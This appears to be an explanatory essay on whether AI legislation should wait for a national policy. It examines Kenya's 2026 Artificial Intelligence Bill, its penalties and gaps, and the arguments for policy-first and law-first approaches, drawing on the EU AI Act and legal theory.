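# Does binding AI law need a settled national policy first?

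## Kenya's AI bill and what the question means

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence disagree about whether to settle their aims before writing binding law. Some first publish a national policy, which states the government's aims and priorities for AI, and then draft the law. Others legislate straight away and leave the choices to be made during drafting, in parliamentary votes and later in court. The order matters because any AI statute settles questions about values, such as how much risk the public should accept and who pays when a system does harm, even if nobody discussed those questions beforehand.

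In late 2026 a committee of Kenya's Senate, the upper house of parliament, advised senators to drop the country's first general AI bill, partly because the national AI policy was not yet in place.

### The dispute in Kenya

The government began with a strategy, a five-year national AI plan that the ministry responsible for information and communications technology (ICT) launched in March 2025. According to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*, the plan needs at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. At the time, the minister, William Kabogo, promised to send parliament an AI bill within four months. In November 2025 the ministry brought together people from government, universities, civil society and startups to draw up a separate national policy on AI and other emerging technologies.

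Members of parliament also made proposals. CIPIT, a technology-law research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, mentions a Robotics and AI Society Bill that stalled and a 2025 motion by the MP Marianne Kitany for a comprehensive regulatory framework. iAfrica reported that Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill came out on 19 February 2026, less than two weeks after the High Court issued an order in a petition over missing AI safeguards. The Senate of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes an independent AI Commissioner, four levels of risk, and duties on anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system, enforced by fines and prison terms. In March, Nyamu defended the bill on the radio as a way to close gaps in older laws whose makers did not foresee AI, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*.

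The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April and sent it to the Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology. Earlier in the same sitting, according to the Senate of Kenya's *Votes and Proceedings* (2026) for that day, Senator Karungo Thang'wa gave notice of a motion for the ministry to develop a policy to promote AI, covering topics including ethical guidelines and supervised testing. The ministry had already been working on a policy for five months, and the bill's sponsor had not waited for it.

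The two efforts overlapped in July. On 28 July allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026) reported that the ministry had opened its draft policy to public comment, with a deadline of 4 August. On 30 July the AI bill came up for its second reading, when a house debates the principle of a bill, and the Senate deferred it. The deferral means little, because the house put off every other bill on the order paper too, according to the Senate of Kenya's *Votes and Proceedings* (2026) for that day. On 10 August the parliamentary monitor Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) still listed the bill at second reading, with no recorded vote.

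Two journalists' accounts of the committee's reasoning emphasise different grounds for its advice. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported on 16 October that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, led on 4 December with the argument that legislation should wait for a national policy. Ngugi's details need some care, because the article describes fines tied to a firm's turnover, while the Senate's digest gives only fixed maximums. The committee can only advise the Senate, which makes the decision.

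If the penalties are too heavy, senators can lower them and pass the rest of the bill. No amendment can fix the lack of a national policy, and that objection would apply equally to a bill with mild penalties. The size of the fines is also disputed, and Joseph Onyango, a professor at Strathmore's business school, thinks they are far too low. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, Onyango (2026) points out that the top fine of five million shillings, about $38,000, is less than an hour's revenue for the largest AI firms. He was concerned with multinationals, whereas the committee was worried about small Kenyan developers. A national policy might have settled in advance whom the law should chiefly target, though the bill did bring the disagreement into the open by specifying a fine.

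### Strategy, policy, statute and regulation

Part of the confusion in Kenya comes from the word "framework", which is used for both a policy and a bill, though the two differ in legal force. In his motion, Thang'wa deplores the lack of a comprehensive framework and asks for a policy. The ministry calls its draft policy a national framework, while the Senate's digest uses the word for the bill.

A strategy, such as Kenya's 2025 document, sets out what the government will do, by when and with how much money. A national policy is a government's published statement of its aims and priorities in a field. It guides ministries and agencies but does not itself bind citizens or firms, so nobody can sue a company for breaching it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and regulators or courts can enforce the duties it creates. In Kenyan and British usage, a regulation is a more detailed rule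 that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by a statute. Nyamu's bill relies heavily on regulations. It names the four risk levels and the sectors where a system counts as high-risk, including health, finance and employment, but the minister would write the detailed criteria in consultation with the AI Commissioner.

Normative policy is the part of a national policy that chooses between values, by deciding how much risk to accept, who bears it and which rights prevail. Much of what governments publish as policy is not normative. The Kenyan ministry says its draft promotes innovation, infrastructure, skills, sustainable development, economic resilience and strategic autonomy, and Kabogo added the protection of fundamental rights. Hardly anyone would object to any of these aims, but they can conflict, for example when a lender's credit-scoring model is accurate and cheap but nobody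 can explain its refusals to the people it turns down. Unless the policy ranks the conflicting aims, it leaves the normative choice to somebody else.

In British-style parliamentary systems, the textbook order is a consultation paper (often called a green paper), a policy paper (often called a white paper), a bill, and, after enactment, regulations. The consultation paper sets out options and invites comment. In the policy paper, the government announces what it has decided, and drafters then turn that decision into clauses. This order mainly constrains ministers, because cabinet rules in many countries require them to get colleagues' approval for a policy before drafting starts. It constrains a bill like Nyamu's much less, since an individual senator sponsors it.

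Kenya's AI sector is already subject to binding general legislation, above all the Data Protection Act of 2019 (EY, 2026). CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* notes that the act gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by automated processing alone. The debate is over whether and when to add a dedicated AI statute.

### What "settled" and "need" can mean

People who say a country needs a settled policy before it legislates may mean several things, some easy to accept and some very demanding.

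A "settled" policy can be written, agreed or stable. It is written if the government has adopted an official text. It is agreed if the main parties, which for AI would include the ministry, the legislature, industry and civil society, accept what the text prescribes. It is stable if it will probably last long enough to guide drafters, regulators and courts. None of these guarantees the others. A ministry can adopt a policy that the opposition promises to scrap, and a country can hold a steady view for decades without anyone writing it down.

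Kenya does poorly on all three. It has a written strategy, but its policy was still a draft for comment in July 2026. Agreement is thin even within one university, where CIPIT regrets the lack of a policy and Onyango urges parliament to amend and pass the bill. On stability, the minister promised a bill within months in March 2025, but in December 2026 a Senate committee wanted legislation to wait. The minister and the committee are separate, so neither has exactly reversed course, but a drafter who took the minister's promise as the country's position would have been badly misled.

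"Need" is ambiguous too. It may mean that the law requires a policy first, that adopting one first is good practice, or that a statute will not work without one.

Kenya's constitution does not require a settled national policy before a binding AI law. Article 109 lets any member of parliament introduce a bill, though money bills must start in the National Assembly, the lower house. Article 10 binds state bodies to national values, including public participation, when they enact laws and when they make policy, without requiring either to come first. The ministry cited the duty of participation when it opened its draft policy to comment, but that duty concerns how the state makes policy, and Nyamu's bill had to go out for comment too. The law firm Bowmans doubts the bill's timing in an analysis published by Afriwise as *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, but the only hurdles it lists are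 the two houses and the president's assent. The Senate read the bill and sent it to committee while the policy was unfinished.

A constitution that made bills invalid without a prior national policy would be unusual, because a ministry could then block any law it disliked by never finishing the policy. That would give the executive a veto at the start of the legislative process. Where governments do require a policy first, they normally do so through cabinet procedure, which binds ministers but not parliament.

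CIPIT makes a modest version of the good-practice claim, writing that a finished policy would "ideally" have supplied the bill's "necessary normative and strategic foundation". Few people would dispute that it is better to think before drafting, but this advice must be weighed against other good practices, such as acting before harm spreads. It therefore cannot by itself show that a legislature ought to hold a bill back.

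A stronger claim is that a statute will not work without a policy. CIPIT comes close to making it when it warns that Kenya's law might be hard to implement because the bill lacks clear criteria for sorting systems by risk and has little grounding in how Kenyans actually use AI. Onyango sees the same gap and proposes that the statute require the Commissioner to publish a national framework for measuring AI risk within twelve months. If that is enough, the law needs a deadline and a competent regulator more than it needs a prior policy. It would fall short only if measuring risk depends on deciding which risks matter most, and an appointed commissioner lacks the standing to decide that for the country. Both policy-first and law-first approaches have been tried in other countries and with other technologies, so there is evidence on this claim.

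The strength of the claim depends on how "need" and "settled" are read. It could mean only that it is good practice to have a written policy first, which is close to a truism. It could also mean that no AI law can work until the main parties agree on a policy and keep agreeing, a condition that many useful statutes would fail.

### The possible orders and the four positions

Kenya's case includes three of the four main sequences of policy and law. The Senate committee wants policy first, then law. Nyamu's bill would put law first, because the Commissioner's functions after enactment would include "developing policies, guidelines, codes of practice and standards" on AI. In practice, Kenya was pursuing both at once by the middle of 2026. Three weeks before news of the consultation on the policy document, Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described a government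 building its AI policy through a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law.

The remaining sequence is policy without law, where a government publishes principles or guidelines and relies on existing statutes for binding rules. India has been an example. Its AI Governance Guidelines came out in November 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. In March 2026, according to Khaitan & Co (2026), an Indian parliamentary committee on communications and information technology recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. Within one year, a committee in India was encouraging its government to move from policy towards law, while its counterpart in Kenya advised the opposite.

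There are four main positions on these sequences. Policy-first advocates hold that a government should choose its aims and values before it binds anyone, because drafters without that guidance will copy other countries' choices or make their own by accident. Law-first advocates hold that parliament should legislate, because a bill makes legislators, regulators or courts decide questions that a policy document lets them leave vague. A third camp holds that the values don't need settling at all, since people who disagree about reasons can still agree on rules, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The fourth camp would delay dedicated statutes until the technology and its harms are clearer, and rely on softer or existing rules meanwhile. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory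 Challenges*, leans towards this view, contrasting Nyamu's bill with a global trend towards flexible principles.

These camps disagree on three matters of fact. One is how hard early statutes are to undo. Lawyers and political scientists call it lock-in when a choice stays in law after the reasons for it have weakened. The more lock-in there is, the stronger the case for deciding the values, or simply waiting, before legislating. Nyamu's bill partly addresses this with a review clause that requires the minister to re-examine the act every three years and report to parliament, though such reviews may not lead to real changes.

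Another question is whether a policy process settles anything. If ministries tend to publish lists of agreeable aims, waiting for the policy will leave the hard choices unmade. News of Kenya's consultation came one week before the deadline for comments, which is little time for a country to debate how much risk it will accept from AI.

The camps also disagree about how much harm delay would do. Onyango estimates that withdrawing the bill for a full redraft would take at least 18 to 24 months, during which companies and public agencies would keep deploying AI systems that affect Kenyans' rights. Kenya has a working data protection act, so calling that period a regulatory vacuum, as Onyango does, is too strong. But the harm from delay does depend on how much of the harm from these systems existing laws can address.

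## The case for settling the policy first

Most people who want Kenya's policy to come first also want an AI law. CIPIT welcomes the bill's attention to human rights and its plan for a regulator, but argues that the bill "preempts key parameters that must be in place" before a country passes binding rules. In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026), Liz Orembo, a research fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa, similarly credits the bill with getting legislators to talk about AI but asks them to let the policy process lead.

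Both want a settled policy, meaning one written down after a consultation wide enough for the main parties to accept the result. Neither asks for a policy that will stay stable for decades, and CIPIT expects Kenya's rules to go through several revisions. The four arguments for settling policy first concern what drafters need to know, how judges read unclear laws, how many people a policy process reaches, and why countries copy foreign statutes.

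### What a drafter needs to know

A legislative drafter works from instructions. To write a duty, the drafter has to know who must act, how much effort is enough and what follows if they fail. Technical facts settle only part of this. For a clause about lenders who score borrowers with AI, engineers can tell the drafter how often a model wrongly refuses people and what an outside audit costs, but not how many wrongful refusals the country should accept to keep small lenders in business. If the government has already taken a position on that, the drafter can write a duty to match. Otherwise the drafter will guess, copy a foreign formula or leave the matter to later regulations.

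Nyamu's bill leaves its risk criteria to later regulations, and Bowmans warns in *Kenya* (2026) that the sectors the bill names are broad enough to cover many routine applications.

Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists seven aims for the bill, including ethical and transparent use, support for innovation, the protection of human rights, and alignment with international standards. The list doesn't establish which aim should yield when two conflict, and the penalties show the problem this omission causes.

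### One ceiling for six offences

Clause 35 of the bill creates nine offences. Six carry a maximum penalty of a five million shilling fine, two years in prison, or both. These are deploying a prohibited system, deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment, making or sharing a harmful deepfake of someone without their consent, breaking the conditions of a supervised test scheme, skipping a workforce impact assessment, and misusing AI in the public sector. The other three carry a maximum of a one million shilling fine, six months in prison, or both. These are disclosure failures, obstruction of the Commissioner, and breaches of the Commissioner's ethical guidelines that cause bias, discrimination or harm.

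The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 statute, also ranks breaches, in a different way.

| Breach | Kenyan bill, maximum | EU AI Act, maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited system | KES 5m, two years | €35m or 7% of world turnover |
| Neglecting the main duties for a high-risk system | KES 5m, two years | €15m or 3% |
| Deepfakes | KES 5m, two years, if harmful and without consent | €15m or 3%, for failing to label them |
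| Other disclosure failures | KES 1m, six months | €15m or 3% |
| Giving the regulator false information | KES 1m, six months | €7.5m or 1% |

In the EU the higher of the two figures normally applies, but small firms face the lower one. Fines are highest for conduct that legislators banned outright, lower for neglecting precautions, and lowest for misleading officials. The fines are administrative, so nobody can be imprisoned under the act itself, but member states can add their own criminal offences, as Italy did for harmful deepfakes in 2025.

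Orembo objects that under the Kenyan bill a government mass surveillance system and a satirical AI image of a politician could attract the same sentence. Orembo is right about the maximum but overlooks the lower tier, which makes the scheme look odder and hard to explain by any principle. A firm that skips a workforce assessment risks the two-year maximum even if nobody loses a job, while one whose breach of the ethical guidelines leads to actual discrimination risks six months.

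Because a maximum penalty is only an upper limit, a magistrate could fine the satirist a token sum and jail the person who ran the surveillance system. But the magistrate would then be deciding, case by case, which offences are more serious.

The drafters needed a decision about what the law punishes. If it punishes harm, discrimination belongs in the top penalty tier and a missed assessment in a lower one. If it punishes neglect of precautions, a missed assessment can stay in the top tier, but the fine should probably increase with the size of the firm. The bill also lets the Commissioner impose administrative fines, which might have addressed this, but it leaves the amounts to regulations.

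Satire requires a separate choice between free speech and protection from false images. The EU act relaxes its labelling rule for evidently satirical work. Orembo finds no equivalent in the Kenyan bill. The bill does let the minister make exceptions for "legitimate uses of image manipulation", so a member of the government would decide how much mockery of the government is legal. Kenyan prosecutors have already brought cases over such images under existing law. They charged David Mokaya, a university student, over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, and he was acquitted only in early 2026.

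Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's clause-by-clause commentary, calls these penalties reasonable and proportionate, a third opinion alongside those of the Senate committee and Onyango. There is no agreed standard for judging the clause, and supporters of settling the policy first say a national policy should supply one.

### How judges fill the gaps

The best legal argument for CIPIT's and Orembo's view comes from how judges interpret statutes, though neither spells it out. When a statute is unclear, judges in the common-law tradition, which Kenya inherited from Britain, often ask what the law was for, a method called purposive interpretation. An early version comes from Heydon's Case, in which an English court in 1584 told judges to ask what the law was before the statute, what was wrong with it, what remedy parliament chose and why. The method works well when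 a statute has one clear purpose, but when it has several that conflict, the judge has to choose between them.

The Kenyan bill has gaps of both kinds. Clause 35 lists the offences, but the part that sets the penalties refers to offences "under section 34", which is about public bodies. This looks like a numbering error, and any judge could see what the drafters meant. A defence lawyer, though, would argue that courts should read criminal law strictly.

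Clause 32 is much harder. It requires anyone who designs or deploys an AI system to do so in a way that "enhances rather than replaces human capabilities". Suppose a call centre brings in a chatbot, dismisses half its staff and doubles the output of the rest. The company has broken the law if the clause exists to protect jobs, but it may have done what parliament wanted if the clause exists to make workers more productive. The bill's stated objects support both readings. The minister would have to make regulations on how a system enhances human capabilities, so an official would choose between the readings first, followed by whichever court heard the challenge. Oraro remarks that the clause could justify rejecting any AI that undermines values, without asking whose values.

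Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, finds similar gaps elsewhere. A Kenyan's right to an explanation for a refused mobile loan may depend on whether credit scoring counts as high-risk, which has yet to be defined in regulations. The bill also does not settle whether the AI Commissioner or the Central Bank prevails when both have authority over a lender.

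In 2016 Kenya's High Court struck down an offence of sending "grossly offensive" messages, partly because the words were too vague. Geoffrey Andare, whom the authorities had charged over a Facebook post, had brought the challenge. The courts could strike down a vague AI offence too, which would be good for free speech but would leave the government without a law it needed.

This argument and the one about drafting show that someone should choose between the aims before the text becomes law, but not that the choice must be made in a separate policy document. Senators could rank the aims in the bill itself, through a purpose clause or better penalties. Supporters of settling policy first can reply that parliaments seldom give themselves enough time. Senate rules gave the ICT committee thirty days to report on a bill covering the whole economy, while a ministry can spend longer. That reply has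 some force, but it is as much an argument against short deadlines as against legislating first.

### Who gets heard

Orembo's argument about participation starts with the bill's sponsor, Nyamu, a nominated senator who owes the seat to a party rather than to a county's voters. The bill also did not come from the ICT committee. Orembo argues that such bills tend to focus on a single issue, sometimes drawn from a politician's own experience, and to overlook national strategies and the constitution.

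Orembo cites Kenya's stalled robotics bill as a precedent. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya petitioned parliament to create a body that would register practitioners and businesses, much as Kenya regulates engineers. Technologists objected that AI spans many sectors and that compulsory registration would stifle innovation, and the bill never got past the draft stage. Its sponsors might have avoided this wasted effort by consulting the technologists first.

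The policy process looks broader on paper. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the draft to a multi-stakeholder committee, and the ministry held a national dialogue on AI in March. But the public had only two weeks to comment on the text, from 21 July to 4 August, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2026). The Senate committee was still taking comments on the bill in early May, about a month after the first reading. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026) came out of that exercise and identified a serious gap in the bill, which had no provision to protect children from AI.

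A policy consultation has the advantage that it can ask people what they want before anybody has clauses to defend. The ministry made little use of this at the final stage, when its form asked respondents to identify a provision and supply the exact wording of their amendment. A nurse who thought hospitals were adopting AI too quickly would have had to find the right sub-paragraph and redraft it.

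The problem is wider than Kenya. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, reports that experts worry that consultations on technology policy in Africa reach only a few elite groups. It also describes a better example from Kenya, the 2025 AI strategy, for which officials used interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and online surveys. Officials developing a policy can consult more people than a senator drafting a bill, but only if they design the process to do so.

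### Copied statutes and the values in them

Countries have long borrowed each other's laws. The legal historian Alan Watson, who popularised the term "legal transplant" in 1974, thought borrowing was the main way that law changes. In a 2003 study of 49 countries, the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor found that legal institutions worked better where people had adapted the imported law or already knew its principles. Supporters of settling policy first can cite this finding, because a government that knows its own aims is better placed to adapt the laws it borrows.

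Nyamu's bill adopts only parts of the EU act. Its risk classification, which Bowmans describes as loosely modelled on the act, has the same four levels, but the bill omits the EU's penalty scale and its lower caps for small firms. Latif points to a larger omission. The EU act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the large systems on which other companies build, and the Kenyan bill does not. A Kenyan bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on an American language model would carry all the duties of a high-risk deployer, and the model's maker would have none. By omitting those duties, the bill makes local firms rather than foreign suppliers bear the cost of safety, which is a value choice.

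Others make the same complaint about burdens. In *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) imagines a university student whose small digital project is subject to rules meant for billion-dollar companies. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) accuses Congress of "copying the wrong homework", because the EU wrote its act for places that build frontier AI, while the Philippines mainly uses it. Ferrer worries more about the country's 1.57 million outsourcing workers, who mostly do tasks that AI can now do.

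A country that writes a policy first may still copy from others. Kenya's draft also takes a risk-based approach. iAfrica reported that the British government was financing the policy process and offering expertise, and the Global Center on AI Governance notes that the Tony Blair Institute helped Zambia with its AI strategy. The centre asks whose priorities such documents express. Some of the borrowing is deliberate, because alignment with international standards is one of the bill's stated aims, and Onyango counts it among the bill's strengths. A policy helps only if its writers decide which foreign choices suit the country and which to drop.

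### When the policy settles little

Policy papers often list values without ranking them. According to UCT Faculty of Law's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), eight principles guide the 2025 strategy, including "local-first" and inclusivity. These two can conflict when a hospital must choose between a Kenyan diagnostic tool and a foreign one that works for more of its patients. A drafter consulting the strategy would face the same difficulty as with the bill's list of objects.

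The 2026 draft policy does better than that, as its defenders can fairly point out. Issaias and Khaoma (2026), in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, report that it would cover foreign providers whose systems have direct and foreseeable effects in Kenya. It would also require critical systems to run on servers inside the country, which puts national control ahead of cheaper foreign hosting, and it includes protections for children. The draft therefore addresses two matters that critics found missing from the bill, foreign suppliers and children. But it leaves one of the hardest choices, who pays when a system does harm, to future legislation.

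Like any national policy, the draft would not bind companies. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital rights group, wants the government to put the draft's principles into legally binding measures, not just mention them. Advocates of settling the policy first see the lack of force as an advantage at this stage, because a ministry can correct a bad policy without going back to parliament. They can also argue that officials who ignore a published policy without giving reasons risk a challenge in court, though this protects people only from arbitrary government decisions and not from careless private companies such as lenders.

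Even as a guide for the state, the draft has a gap. Kambua (2026), in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, notes that the draft promises a new AI act and a governing council but does not acknowledge the bill already before the Senate. Defenders of settling the policy first could say that this proves their point, since enacting the bill now might leave Kenya with a commissioner and a council doing the same job. But the omission also shows that a ministry can spend months on a policy without addressing the most obvious question.

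The next government may drop the policy. South Africa's communications department called its draft a "point of departure", in a notice quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), and later withdrew it. Kenya votes in 2027, and a new minister could shelve the policy far more easily than parliament could repeal an act. Defenders of settling the policy first answer that agreement protects a policy better than legal form does, and they can cite Britain's Warnock committee, whose 1984 report on embryo research shaped a later statute. But that answer works only if the main parties have accepted the policy, and a text that one ministry wrote and opened to comment for two weeks doesn't meet that standard.

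The EU's penalties, which Orembo considers the better model, also complicate the case. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal put breaches of the training-data rules in the top penalty tier, alongside prohibited systems. Legislators had moved them to a lower tier by 2024, so the EU settled part of its ranking while negotiating the bill. Supporters of settling policy first can answer that the Commission had already chosen a risk-based approach in a 2020 white paper, leaving legislators to argue about where each breach belonged in a scheme they broadly accepted.

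## The case for legislating first

People who favour legislating first think societies usually settle their values by arguing over the clauses of a law, as the EU's legislators did when they ranked breaches of the AI Act. They argue that countries pass laws because their citizens disagree, so it is strange to demand agreement beforehand. The best-known defender of this view is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose *Law and Disagreement* (1999) is about democracy in general, not AI.

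### Deciding without agreeing

Waldron starts from two facts that he calls the circumstances of politics. Citizens feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action", and they disagree about what it should be (quoted in Latham-Gambi 2020, *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*). Citizens could act together if they agreed, or agree to differ, as people do about religion, if they didn't need a common decision. Kenyans who disagree about AI credit scoring can do neither, because the law will either require a lender to audit its model or let it skip the audit.

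Some philosophers would choose whichever decision procedure is most likely to give the right answer about people's rights. Waldron objects that this begs the question, since people need a procedure because they disagree about the right answer. The same objection applies to making parliament wait until the main parties accept a set of values, because that leaves the dispute with the people who couldn't resolve it. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, thinks the argument even counts against theories that base political authority on a shared public conception of justice. An agreed national policy would be a modest version of such a conception.

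A supporter of settling policy first can answer that the government needs only to announce a policy, even if some people reject it. This answer no longer requires agreement, so the question becomes who should decide. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, sets out Thomas Hobbes's older argument that people who fight over justice need a decision-maker, and any decision-maker will do. By that standard, a minister is as good as a parliament. To favor a legislature, Waldron must also argue that it treats citizens more equally, because representatives of the losing side take part in the debate and vote. When a ministry consults the public, its opponents can comment but not vote.

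The American law professors Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer reached a similar view of law when they argued in 1997 that other officials should follow the US Supreme Court's reading of the constitution even when they think it mistaken. In *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), a reply to their critics, they base this argument on the claim that settling what people should do is "a central moral function of law". A settled rule lets people coordinate and spares them from arguing every case afresh. It may also lead to fewer mistakes than if everyone acted on their own judgement. For example, under a clear rule on who pays for a wrong AI diagnosis, a Kenyan hospital could buy insurance and an insurer could price it, even if both would have preferred a different rule.

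They concede that a bad enough settlement may be worse than none, a point Alexander (2026) repeats in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, an essay in memory of Schauer. The argument is therefore strong for rules that are valuable mainly because everyone knows them, such as rules on who pays for a wrong diagnosis. It is much weaker for a rule that could send a satirist to prison, because certainty would do little to make up for that harm.

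Latham-Gambi also doubts that law reliably ends disagreement, and cites a New York case from 1889, Riggs v. Palmer. A grandson had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The judges agreed that he deserved nothing and disagreed only about whether the law allowed them to refuse him. Latham-Gambi concludes that people should respect law mainly because doing so expresses a commitment to acting together, which holds even when the law is unclear. That is a reason to obey an unclear AI act once it exists, but not a reason for senators to pass one.

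### What a bill makes people decide

Anyone drafting a bill must settle questions that a policy paper can leave open, such as how to define AI. The Kenyan bill covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from its inputs. A spam filter and a cancer-screening tool both fit this definition, so the bill relies on its risk levels to separate them.

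The definition and the labelling rules then raise questions that a general discussion of values would miss. During Kenya's 2024 protests against a finance bill, young people built a chatbot called Corrupt Politicians GPT, which described corruption cases involving politicians. Orembo can't tell whether such tools would break the AI bill's rules on AI content that resembles existing people. A policy could endorse both free expression and protection from disinformation without answering that question, but a senator who wants to protect the chatbot has to draft an exemption, which other senators have to accept or reject.

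The bill also distributes power. According to the Senate of Kenya, its advisory committee reserves seats for the ministry, the data protection regulator, the national science commission, experts in ethics and human rights, the counties and civil society, but none for companies or developers. The president could remove the AI Commissioner for incompetence on the minister's recommendation, which could affect how freely the Commissioner investigates the government. Critics can attack these choices about whom to trust because the bill makes them specific.

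One example is the Senate committee's complaint, reported by Ngugi, that the bill was too heavy for a young sector. The committee was responding to actual penalties when it put the survival of small firms ahead of deterrence. Even Orembo concedes that the bill has "usefully forced" AI governance into the legislative conversation.

A recorded vote lets voters see which legislators supported a policy. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live facial recognition in public places, after rejecting an amendment that would have let police use it in some cases. National governments wanted exceptions, and the final act allows police to use it for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Voters can look up which members supported the full ban.

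Kenyan senators have not had to make that choice, and they might not have to even if they vote on the bill. The bill makes it an offence to deploy a system with "unacceptable risk", described only as one that poses severe threats, and lets the minister make exceptions by regulation. A senator could vote for the ban without deciding whether it covers police cameras that recognise faces. Legislators have to make only the choices that drafters write into a bill, so drafters can avoid an argument almost as easily as the writers of a policy can.

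### Who decides in the meantime

When parliament leaves a question open, judges may have to answer it with less precise tools. In early 2026 three Kenyans, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, petitioned the High Court at Kerugoya over the lack of AI safeguards. Nation.Africa's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* reports that they argued the ministry had violated its duty to protect constitutional rights by delaying a policy, legislation and regulations. They said the Data Protection Act has no specific rules on algorithmic discrimination and doesn't require impact assessments for high-risk AI.

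The petitioners also asked the court to bar the government from deploying or authorising high-risk AI systems until the case was decided. Judge Edward Muriithi treated the application as urgent but refused to order a halt without hearing the other side, because the application was so broad (Walter, 2026, *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*). He set a hearing for 19 February, the same date as Nyamu's bill.

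The refusal shows a problem that a statute could reduce. No Kenyan act defines high-risk AI, so the judge would have had to decide which systems to stop in hospitals, banks and police stations after hearing from only one side. Under an act with defined categories, a petitioner could ask the court to enforce a particular duty against a particular body. But the petition only partly supports legislating first, because the petitioners wanted both a statute and a national policy, and asked the court to make the government publish a draft of the policy.

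Another Kenyan court did make a rule. Radio Generation's *Court rules undisclosed AI drafting of pleadings violates fair trial* reports that a judge dismissed a litigant's case and barred the litigant from filing machine-generated documents in any court unless a Kenyan law allows people to draft with AI. The judge thought unregulated use would undermine access to justice and equality before the law. Others could argue that AI drafting improves access for people who can't afford a lawyer. Parliament has not debated the question, so the litigant is subject to the judge's ban.

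### Collingridge's dilemma

Supporters of legislating first also worry that AI will become harder to control the longer governments wait. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement of this worry in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could control it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once people can see the harms, bringing the technology under control is "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

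AI becomes harder to regulate as people build their lives and businesses around it. A hospital that buys an AI triage system may redesign its wards, retrain its nurses and stop hiring staff for the work the system does. If the system turns out to give some patients too low a priority, the hospital, its supplier and its insurers all have reasons to resist a ban.

People who want an AI statute now can cite Collingridge's dilemma because technology gets harder to control over time, while people who want to wait can cite it because little is known about a technology's effects early on. Genus and Stirling find that scholars of responsible innovation are similarly selective, often citing the dilemma but seldom engaging with the rest of Collingridge's argument.

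The rest of Collingridge's argument supports neither camp outright. He did not accept that governments were stuck, and *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) stresses that he criticised the dilemma himself. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct once they learned more. They should keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and control how entrenched any one of them becomes. For instance, a country can change course more easily if its power system is made of many small plants instead of a few giant ones.

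His advice was about technologies, but legislators may also need to correct a statute they passed in ignorance. On that reading, he would favour an early AI law with duties that regulators can adjust, and would distrust one that creates offices and industries with an interest in keeping it unchanged. Nyamu's bill has some of the flexibility he wanted, since the Commissioner would periodically recommend new risk classifications to the minister. Those who want to wait have their own evidence on how hard early statutes are to correct in practice.

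Forty years of experience have also made the dilemma less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, argues that governments have often managed new technologies well when those technologies caused harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Governments struggle more when the risks depend on how people behave, or when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

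The dilemma supports early law for some uses of AI much more than for others. A biased credit model harms a borrower much as a biased loan officer does, so a legislature already knows enough to write duties about it. Nobody can say with the same confidence how millions of people will change if they take advice from a chatbot every day, so a detailed statute on that would be largely guesswork.

### An American statute that declared a policy

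A legislature can also put the national policy inside the statute, as the United States did with its National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Section 101 declares that federal policy is to create conditions in which "man and nature can exist in productive harmony", and lists goals such as healthy surroundings and a high standard of living. Section 102 orders federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the harm and the alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate, had urged Congress to add such a duty because he expected agencies to ignore a declaration alone.

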